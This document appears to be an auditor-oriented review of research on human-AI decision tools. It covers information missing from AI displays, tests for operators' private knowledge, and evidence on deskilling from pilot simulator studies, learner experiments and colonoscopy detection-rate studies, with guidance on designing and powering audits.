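There is little direct experimental evidence on model blindness, and few researchers use the term. Related work usually uses the terms "private information", "side information" or "complementary information", so an auditor who searches only for "model blindness" will miss most of it.

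*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes one of the closest experiments. Online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. Everyone saw six charts about the proposed landing. Some also saw context about satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of the people who saw this context had to answer questions about it. For each of ten landings, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

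In one phase, with 90 participants, the AI was always right, so agreeing with it meant being right. People with context agreed with it more often in their initial decisions. But final agreement averaged around 90% with or without context, because the AI's correct advice made up for the missing information.

In another phase, with 90 different participants, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. When it was wrong, people with more context agreed with it less often (p = 0.0006), and their average agreement fell towards 40%. Context only reduced the harm, and people who had it reported more effort and mental demand.

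The researchers chose context that matched the information the AI used, so the experiment shows what can happen when a display hides the tool's inputs, but not what happens when the tool lacks the decisive fact. Participants did not need experience with the task to take part, and only about 30 people in each phase worked at each level of context. A test like the evacuation example, with real emergency managers, would give much more direct evidence.

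### Detecting knowledge that nobody has listed

An inventory can contain only facts that somebody thinks of. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test that can detect whether experts use unrecorded information, even if nobody can say what it is. The test pairs cases whose recorded data are identical or nearly identical, then swaps the experts' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. It repeats this many times and compares the errors in the real decisions with the errors in the swapped ones. Swapping should make little difference if the experts use only the recorded data, so if the real decisions are nearly always better, the experts are probably using something else.

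In a simple version of the test, physicians see ten pairs of patients. The two patients in each pair have identical records, but only one needs to be in hospital. Suppose the physicians admit one patient from each pair and choose correctly in nine of the ten. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well only about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024).

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but the test gave strong evidence that their decisions contained information the score lacked. A hospital that compared only accuracy might have automated the decision and lost that information.

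The test does not identify the missing information or measure its value. It can also mislead if the paired patients' records are not similar enough, because the physicians may be responding to recorded differences. An auditor looking for model blindness should run the test on decisions that operators made without the tool. Operators who already work from the tool's display may no longer see the missing information, so the test could find nothing even though they have lost something valuable by using the tool.

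Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that an algorithm can't tell apart but people can. They found that algorithms often did better than people on average, but that human judgment could improve the predictions for specific cases, which can be identified in advance. An emergency service could use this approach to decide which cases a manager should review with the full data.

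Combining people with a tool is most promising when they make different errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, a decision-maker can follow strategies that are guaranteed to improve expected results. In the evacuation example, managers with the raw data are right in most of the cases where the tool is wrong, whereas managers with only the display are wrong in most of them and so are a much weaker safeguard.

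### Measuring what the information is worth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much a piece of information could add to decisions that people or software have already made. In simplified notation:

added value = R(decisions + information) − R(decisions)

R is the best average score an ideal user could achieve from what is in the brackets. The ideal user knows how often each combination of decision and information occurs with each outcome. In practice, the researchers estimate this by fitting a predictive algorithm to past cases.

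Suppose an ideal user who knew only the unaided managers' decisions could get 84% of evacuation cases right, and 85% with the surge forecast as well. The forecast adds only one point, so the managers were already using most of its useful information. Now suppose the figures for managers with the tool are 86% and 93%, so the forecast adds seven points. If the auditor randomly assigned managers to the two conditions, the larger gain suggests that the tool has stopped them from using the forecast.

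The auditor can also run the calculation in reverse, starting from the tool's output and measuring how much the operators' unaided decisions would add to it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) checks for private information in a similar way, by testing whether people's decisions raise the best achievable score above what the AI's inputs allow.

Guo and colleagues tried their method on chest X-rays, comparing five AI models with radiologists' written reports and using blood tests as the reference standard. Each model and the reports contained information that the other lacked. In a second demonstration, on detecting faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total information value and unaided people's decisions about 15%. Decisions that people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so people left much of its information unused. A flickering face also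 added more information to people's decisions than to the AI's predictions, which suggests that people were overlooking a useful sign.

These figures measure what an ideal decision-maker could do with the information, a limitation noted in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier version of this approach. Real people may gain much less. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two facts that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. That model's added value, measured in percentage error, was more than twice the other's. Yet people's average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with the more informative model and 6.0 with the other. Highlighting where the more informative model had information that people lacked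 increased the reduction to 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for an ordinary explanation. An auditor can use the method to find promising information, but still has to test whether operators make better decisions when they get it.

### Choosing what to show

Showing operators everything may not be the best remedy. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013), an online copy of a 1990s paper, warns that clutter could cause delay, confusion and worse decisions. It describes a system that used the expected value of revealing information to decide which data to highlight in colour.

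*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models how people interpret the facts that software selects. A "naive" reader takes the displayed facts at face value and fills in the rest with a best guess. A "sophisticated" reader also considers why the software left something out. Suppose a display shows the storm surge forecast only when it is dangerous. If no forecast appears, a sophisticated manager infers that the surge is small, while a naive one assumes it is about average for such a storm. But if the tool never receives surge forecasts, the sophisticated manager's inference is wrong, and she may be more confident in it than the naive manager is in his guess. The display therefore needs to distinguish "low surge" from "no surge data".

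In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area, software that chose up to ten facts to suit each home reduced the loss from wrong estimates by more than half, compared with a fixed set of facts. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts, because extra information can sometimes mislead more than it helps. The simulated readers were mathematical models, so an auditor would have to check the result with real operators. The software chose only from data it already had, and no method of highlighting can show operators a surge forecast that the tool never received.

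## Measuring what operators can do without the tool

When a decision tool fails, patients depend on what the nurse can do without it. An auditor can test this by switching the tool off, but a low score does not prove that the tool caused her to lose a skill. She may never have had the skill, she may not be trying, or she may need an hour to get used to working alone.

### Building the test

The best time to start measuring is before the tool arrives. Suppose a hospital plans to introduce a display next year that warns nurses when patients are deteriorating. The auditor collects 120 past cases with known outcomes and divides them into three sets of 40, each with the same mix of easy and difficult cases. Every nurse judges one set before the display arrives, another a year later and the last after three years, so she never sees the same case twice.

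Three sets of cases are never exactly equal in difficulty, so Trattner recommends rotating them. Here, a third of the nurses start with each set, so a hard set lowers some scores at every stage and the averages stay comparable.

The cases should also differ in how closely they resemble everyday work. A nurse may still do well with another surgical patient who has a typical infection but struggle with a maternity patient who shows different signs of decline.

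A delay between using the tool and taking the test separates lasting changes from brief ones. Operators tested immediately may do badly because they are briefly disoriented without the tool, or do well with a newly learned method that they forget within a week. For staff who use a tool every day, a practical time to test is the start of a shift after several days off.

The nurses also need a comparison group that has kept working without the display and takes the same tests, because people often improve just by repeating a task. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the 75 people who never asked for AI help went from 2.0 correctly placed objects a minute to 3.9 in a study that took about an hour. If nurses with the display score the same after three years while their colleagues elsewhere improve, a before-and-after comparison will miss the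 difference. A hospital with no suitable neighbouring hospital for comparison can randomly choose some of its own nurses to practise regularly on past cases with the display off.

Judging a patient takes several skills, such as noticing a change in the vital signs, working out its likely cause and deciding whom to see first. The auditor should score each skill separately, because they may decline at different rates.

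### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a flight simulator at a NASA research centre. The seven captains and nine first officers averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Each flew with a second pilot who worked for the researchers and carried out tasks on request, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

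The researchers took away different parts of the automation to test different skills:

- **Hand flying.** Pilots switched off the autopilot and, in some flights, also the flight director, which shows them how to steer.
- **Navigation.** Pilots worked without the flight management computer, which follows the planned route and shows the aircraft on a map. They had to use charts and radio beacons.
- **Recognising failures.** Without telling the pilots, the researchers disabled the system that warns of instrument failures. They then made the altimeter, the heading indicator and the airspeed readings go wrong in separate events.

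The 16 pilots still flew mostly well by hand, although only 2 said they ever practised with all of these steering aids off. When they flew the arrival from the basic instruments, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses, 5 of 48 altitudes and 7 of 48 speeds. With the autopilot on, they strayed from 0, 1 and 4, and the differences were not statistically significant. The missed approach was harder, and in one of the two hand-flown conditions pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

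Navigation without the computer went worse, as the table shows.

| Navigation task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
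| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |

None of the pilots had recently practised with radio beacons, but 15 of the 16 could still tune one and fly to it, so forgetting how to use the equipment does not explain most of the errors. Pilots made those errors when they had to keep track of where they were and what to do next, which the computer normally does for them.

Only one of the 16 pilots got through the navigation test without any of the errors in the table, and three went below the minimum altitude, which can lead to a crash into the ground. An overall score would have hidden this. The pilots made 27 errors in 160 chances, a success rate of 83%, or 87% with the arrival that they flew from basic instruments included. An airline that saw only this figure might conclude that its pilots were a little rusty.

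The instrument failures show that operators can be good at one part of a narrow skill and poor at another. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, and eight did so at least four times. An auditor who recorded only whether pilots noticed a problem would have given them almost perfect scores.

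Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so they could not measure a decline. Some of the tasks, particularly the airspeed failure, might have been too hard for pilots of any generation. They describe a 1971 experiment that gives better evidence of decline. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had declined surprisingly little, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, tracking their position and recognising abnormal situations. The airline pilots in Casner's study showed the same pattern, so they had probably lost some of their navigation skill, but nobody knows how much.

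About every two minutes, the researchers also asked pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their skills by actively following what the computer does. But less able pilots may find it harder to concentrate, and a correlation among 16 people can't show which explanation is right.

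### Learners who lose access to AI

Randomised experiments have the comparison group that the pilot study lacked, but most of their participants were learning something or working on unfamiliar problems. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that gave complete answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone answered the same three test questions alone. The session took about 15 minutes.

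| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the improved fractions experiment.

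The loss in the fractions experiment looks real, but the original version probably exaggerated it. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. They also excluded people who failed an attention check. In total, they removed 43 of the 163 participants without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. In the improved version, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took without AI at the start. They removed about 12% of each group, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with an interval of roughly 1 to 12.

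In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, on reading code and on finding errors in it. The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. With only 26 people in each group, the true loss could be anything from small to very large.

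*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the largest of these trials, in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about a thousand high-school students to practise mathematics with a GPT-4 assistant, with a scaffolded tutor or without AI. The tutor used the same model but gave hints instead of solutions. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary assistant did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Those with the scaffolded tutor did 127% better in practice and had no statistically detectable loss in the exam.

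This suggests that a tool that leaves some of the work to the learner can avoid the harm, although failing to detect a loss does not show that there was none. As in the logic-puzzle experiment, scores with the tool were a poor predictor of performance without it.

Comparing people by how they chose to use AI gives weaker evidence. In the improved fractions experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But the 37 who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had one. Both groups had worked without help, so the difference probably reflects what kind of person declines it. Shen and Tamkin found quiz averages of 65% to 86% for three ways of using AI that kept developers thinking, and 24% to 39% for three others. Each average comes from only about four people,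 who chose for themselves how to use the AI.

Other studies found no loss of skill. Trattner reports that Karny and colleagues (2024) gave people AI help with a task that required a series of decisions in a changing situation. The help improved their performance while they had it, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning afterwards.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, used Othello, a board game in which the player with more of the 64 discs at the end wins. In the opening puzzle, 111 people with an AI assistant averaged 27.3 discs, and 100 people without one averaged 21.5. In two later puzzles that everyone played alone, the people who had started with the assistant averaged 0.25 more discs per game than the others, with an interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. They also rated their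 unaided play as more successful than the other group rated theirs, although they did not reliably play better.

This result could still be consistent with the fractions experiments. A loss of 0.58 discs would be about a fifth of the typical spread between players, roughly the same proportion as the loss in the improved fractions experiment. The Othello players also had to send the assistant at least five messages, which may have made them think harder than people who can simply ask for an answer.

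Using AI can either raise or lower people's later unaided performance. Fan reports a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 of the typical spread in scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. In a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Because the effect varies, an auditor cannot look up the likely loss for a new tool and has to measure it.

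### From learners to experienced professionals

None of these experiments tested whether people who are already good at a job lose that ability. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the 52 developers as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They were still beginners with this library, so they had no skill with it to lose. Fan points out that the same person can be an expert in one task and a learner in another.

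The effect on professionals could be smaller or larger. Skills that people have practised for decades may resist fading, as hand flying seems to. But a radiologist may use a tool for years, and Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effects of a 15-minute session would build up or wear off. They tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the loss lasts even until the next day.

Motivation differs too, because an online participant on a fixed fee can skip a fraction problem and still be paid, while a nurse has to care for every patient. The experiments are useful as warnings and as models of how to run a test, but they can't be used to estimate how much skill a hospital's staff have lost. Almost nobody has measured that directly, except in studies of colonoscopy.

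### Finding the cause of a low score

In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, nurses who had used the display for three years caught 68 of 100 deteriorating patients without it, compared with 78 at the sister hospital. Some other explanations are worth testing before the auditor attributes the 10-patient gap to lost skill.

**Lower effort.** People who are used to quick answers may give up sooner. In the improved fractions experiment, the group that had used AI solved 6 fewer problems in every 100, skipping 3 more and getting 3 more wrong. Nobody knows how many of the skipped problems they could have solved. Liu and colleagues had told these participants that their pay did not depend on right answers. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people earned a small bonus for each puzzle they solved, and those with earlier access to cheap AI help were as accurate as everyone else, though slower.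 Pay may explain part of the contrast, but the tasks differed and neither experiment varied the pay for the final test.

An auditor can vary effort by offering a reward for correct decisions to a randomly chosen half of the nurses at each hospital. Suppose the reward raises the score from 68 to 76 among nurses who had the display and from 78 to 79 at the sister hospital. The gap then falls from 10 patients to 3, which means low effort was the main problem. If both scores rise by only a point, effort explains very little of the gap.

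A nurse who has relied on the display may do worse without it because the unaided task is unfamiliar. She may have forgotten where the laboratory results are in the electronic record, or may need to work out an order for checking a dozen patients. The auditor can give a randomly chosen half of each group a few unscored warm-up cases, without telling them the right answers. If the warm-up closes most of the gap, a short refresher could probably fix the problem.

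**Selection.** The nurses who take the test may not be typical, as in METR's second trial, where many programmers avoided working without AI. Suppose the hospital invites 40 nurses, and the 30 who agree average 74. If the 10 who declined would have averaged 60, all 40 would have averaged 70.5. The auditor should also try to trace nurses who have left since the first test. Exclusion rules also matter, as the original fractions experiment showed. An auditor should never exclude operators based on their work with the tool.

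The remaining possibility is that the nurses have lost skill. To find out how easily they can regain it, the auditor can run a recovery test, which repeats the unaided session several times with new cases. The table shows two possible results over three weekly sessions.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister hospital | 78 | 79 | 79 |
| Nurses with the display, if they recover quickly | 68 | 74 | 77 |
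| Nurses with the display, if they do not | 68 | 69 | 70 |

If the gap quickly shrinks from 10 patients to 2, the hospital can probably maintain the nurses' skill with occasional unaided sessions. If the gap is still 9 patients after three weeks, the nurses need proper retraining. The sister hospital has to repeat the sessions too, because some of the improvement comes from getting used to the test.

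The auditor should not give feedback between sessions, because the sessions would then teach the nurses as well as test them. Even without feedback, each session gives some practice. A quick recovery therefore shows that the skill was easy to restore, but it may still have faded.

The auditor must also report the score from the session that matches the hospital's question. If the display fails without warning, nurses won't have time for a warm-up or two weeks of practice. To plan for such a failure, the hospital needs the first-session score of 68, even if the nurses would be back to 77 by the third session.

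### Detecting never-skilling

A trainee has no earlier skill to lose, so comparing trainees with their own past scores cannot reveal never-skilling. Suppose new nurses, tested without the display, catch 40 of 100 deteriorating patients on their first day and 62 after a year of working with it. If the previous year's trainees learned without the display and caught 75 at the same stage, the new nurses have improved but still catch 13 fewer patients than that group did.

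The auditor therefore has to compare cohorts, meaning groups of trainees who started in different years or learned under different conditions. The cohorts should take the test after the same amount of training, with the tool off, on cases of equal difficulty.

Cohorts can differ for many reasons, such as weaker applicants, a new curriculum or fewer experienced nurses to learn from. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares cohorts of competitive programmers and finds a real difference in how they practise. Its tests show that skill alone does not explain the difference and that it does not come from established programmers taking up AI, but the paper concludes that these tests do not establish AI as the cause.

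A hospital can improve this estimate by also following trainees at another hospital that doesn't use the display, over the same years. If their scores fell from 74 to 70 between the two cohorts, something other than the display probably explains about 4 of the 13 patients, which leaves 9. This assumes that scores at the two hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the display.

Introducing the tool to different groups at different times can provide a similar comparison. Trattner describes a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The students chose when to start, so the estimate depends on early and late adopters' scores having followed similar trends beforehand. A hospital can avoid that weakness by randomly choosing which wards' trainees get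 the display first.

The recovery test is also useful here. If trainees who learned with the display catch up after a month of unaided practice, the hospital can add that month to their training. But the hospital has only one chance to test the last cohort that learned without the display. If it gives everyone the tool at once without testing anyone first, it will need a comparison group from another hospital, which may not exist.

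## Interpreting a fall in field performance: the colonoscopy studies

Most of the direct evidence on whether experienced professionals lose skill by using a decision tool comes from studies of colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor removes any they find. The tools in these studies draw a box on the live video around anything that resembles a growth.

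### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers collected records from about three months before and three months after the introduction. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, to allow for doctors getting used to the tool. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

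| | Procedures | Procedures that found an adenoma | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after it arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Aided, after it arrived | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

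The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, though the Polish researchers also counted cancers. Hospitals watch this rate because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that the rate predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Software that points out extra tiny adenomas could therefore raise the rate without preventing more cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that these tools reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it. The main Polish comparison largely avoids the problem of software raising the rate, because the doctors worked unaided in both periods.

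The rate is not the same as sensitivity, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. It depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

detection rate = share of patients who have an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

If 40% of patients have an adenoma and doctors find an adenoma in 71% of those patients, the adenoma detection rate is 28.4%. The rate falls to 22.4% if doctors find adenomas in only 56% of the patients who have them, or if doctors still find them in 71% but only 31.5% of patients have one. An auditor can't tell these two cases apart from a before-and-after comparison without knowing that the share of patients with an adenoma stayed the same.

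### Did the patients change?

The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate, since men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it, but age probably explains only a small part of the fall in detection. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, a gap of about 21 percentage points. For age alone to lower the overall rate by 6 points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 points, far more than a three-year shift in the median suggests. Adjusting for the recorded differences barely changed the odds ratio, which moved from 0.70 to 0.69.

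Unrecorded differences are harder to dismiss. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Their adjusted analysis grouped these patients with everyone else who had no alarm symptoms, including those under surveillance after earlier growths. The reason for a colonoscopy can matter a great deal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of surveillance patients but only 30% of patients with symptoms.

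Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. If half of the later patients belonged to a new, lower-risk group and the rest were like the earlier patients, doctors would have needed to find adenomas in 16.4% of the new group to bring the overall rate down to 22.4%. That is low but not absurd, given the 14.8% among patients under 60. However, the rate fell for every recorded reason for referral, although none of those falls was statistically significant on its own.

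### Workload, season and speed

The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that doctors may have found less because they were busier and more tired. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. If these replaced screening procedures that the centres had stopped doing, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

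The four centres also contributed nearly equal numbers of procedures to the earlier count (197, 198, 199 and 201), which would be a remarkable coincidence if these were all the eligible procedures. If each centre instead supplied a sample of about 200 records, part of the apparent doubling comes from how the researchers collected the data. The researchers do not explain the similarity, so an auditor would want to check the counts against the centres' appointment books.

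Withdrawal time would help test the workload explanation, because a hurried doctor pulls the camera out faster and sees less. The researchers list their lack of data on it among the study's limitations. If withdrawals had become faster on both aided and unaided days, workload would be the likely cause. If they had become faster only on unaided days, the auditor should look at how doctors behave without the tool.

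The two periods also fell in different seasons, which Sánchez lists among the unresolved explanations. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they kept the period short to limit other changes over time, and that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. This defence also weakens their explanation. If three months is too short for other influences to change the skill of someone with 28 years of experience, it is hard to see why the tool would erode it so quickly. Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who is used to waiting for the tool to draw a box might well search less actively on a day without it.

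A change of habit could still harm patients, but it might disappear after a few unaided sessions, and the recovery test described earlier could show whether it does. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a related possibility they call skill reallocation, in which doctors practise the tool's part of the job less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

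### What the aided procedures show

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the article does not make clear whether chance determined who had an unaided procedure after the tool arrived. If staff could book particular patients on particular days, the aided and unaided groups may have differed. Even perfect randomisation would make these groups comparable only with each other, not with patients from the autumn, so the 6-point fall could still reflect confounding.

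The aided procedures still provide a check, because they took place in the same months as the later unaided ones. In the terms used earlier, the tool had an availability effect of 25.3 − 22.4 = 2.9 points, with an interval from about 1.5 points worse to 7.5 points better. The apparent skilling effect was −6.0 points, and the apparent global effect was 25.3 − 28.4 = −3.1 points. If only the tool had changed, the centres would have found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with the tool than they had before it was introduced.

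An earlier trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the detection rate on aided days should have been about 34%. It was lower, so whatever lowered the unaided rate probably lowered the aided rate too. A change in patients or workload would lower both. Lost skill could also do so, for instance if doctors were showing less of the bowel to the camera, since the tool can only mark what appears on the screen. But if doctors had only become less alert to visible adenomas, the tool's boxes should have made up for much of the loss.

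In Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*, Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, suggests that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of these tools because their unaided doctors had already used them and become worse. This is the carry-over problem again. A meta-analysis of 44 trials found detection rates of 44.7% with a tool and 36.7% without. As Zhou says, nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from carry-over without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had already used the tool.

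### Other outcomes and uneven results

The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate. The fall was not statistically significant, as the interval for the change ran from 0.24 fewer to 0.01 more. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that the study's other outcomes fit poorly with real skill loss because they did not significantly decline, but for this outcome it mistakes a non-significant fall for no fall.

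The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous. Doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, but the interval includes changes of 0.03 in either direction, about half the original figure. The number of adenomas in patients who had at least one also barely changed, from 1.91 to 1.92. If doctors were overlooking more adenomas, they should have found fewer in these patients too, so this result fits a change in patients slightly better. But that interval is also wide, and none of these outcomes is conclusive.

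The centres differed considerably. The later figures below come from subtracting each centre's earlier counts from its totals.

| Centre | Unaided, before | Unaided, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 points |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 points |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 points |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 points |

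The two centres with the highest starting rates fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a centre that did unusually well in one period, partly by luck, tends to do less well in the next. Centre 3 accounts for about half of the overall fall. Without it, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the interval for the change runs from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 0.6. The fall was also uneven across doctors. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The five women performed about a quarter of the procedures but account for roughly two thirds of the fall.

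In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials with carefully chosen control conditions. Likewise, a hospital that saw this pattern in its own records would have good reason to start a better audit, but not enough evidence to conclude that its doctors had lost skill.

### How many procedures an audit needs

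Budzyń and colleagues worked from existing records and made no sample-size calculation. An auditor who plans ahead can work out how many procedures would give an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of a given size, which statisticians call 80% power. For two detection rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

procedures per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.377 ÷ 0.0036, or about 820 procedures in each period. The Polish study had 795 and 648. An audit would need about 3,400 procedures in each period to detect a fall half as large, from 28.4% to 25.4%.

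These figures assume that every doctor's performance changes by the same amount. Suppose instead that the average fall is 6 points and individual changes have a standard deviation of 5 points. An audit of 19 doctors would then need about 1,150 procedures per period instead of 820, and an audit of ten would need about 1,800. With five doctors, no number of procedures would be enough, because even an auditor who knew exactly how those five had changed couldn't conclude much about endoscopists in general.

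The published interval for the fall in the Polish study treats each procedure as independent. The adjusted analysis allows each doctor a different starting level but apparently assumes the same change for all of them. Both intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the results varied so much between centres and doctors.

The study is much less informative about individuals. Its 19 Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 unaided procedures before the tool was introduced and 34 after. With 40 procedures in each period, the confidence interval for one doctor's change in detection rate extends about 19 percentage points in either direction. A doctor whose ability had not changed would still have roughly a one in four chance of showing a fall of 6 points or more. Only four of the 19 doctors improved, which is useful evidence about the group, but 40 cases are too few to justify disciplining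 or retraining any one doctor.

### Studies that found no loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre in Japan from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed a detection tool in half of its endoscopy rooms. From 5,717 eligible patients, the researchers matched 2,356 who had an aided colonoscopy with 2,356 similar patients who had an unaided one. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 endoscopists.

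The researchers tracked performance with cumulative summation (CUSUM), a running total that rises when a doctor finds an adenoma and falls when the doctor does not. If the expected rate is 25%, for example, each success adds 0.75 and each failure subtracts 0.25, so the total stays level for a doctor who performs as expected. In unaided procedures, doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool arrived continued to improve, while the others showed no significant change.

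An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the "first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, though it notes that the research team included developers of the tool. The claim is too strong, because all the doctors had access to the tool and nobody knows whether they would have improved more without it. Pedersen and colleagues make a similar criticism of the long study period.

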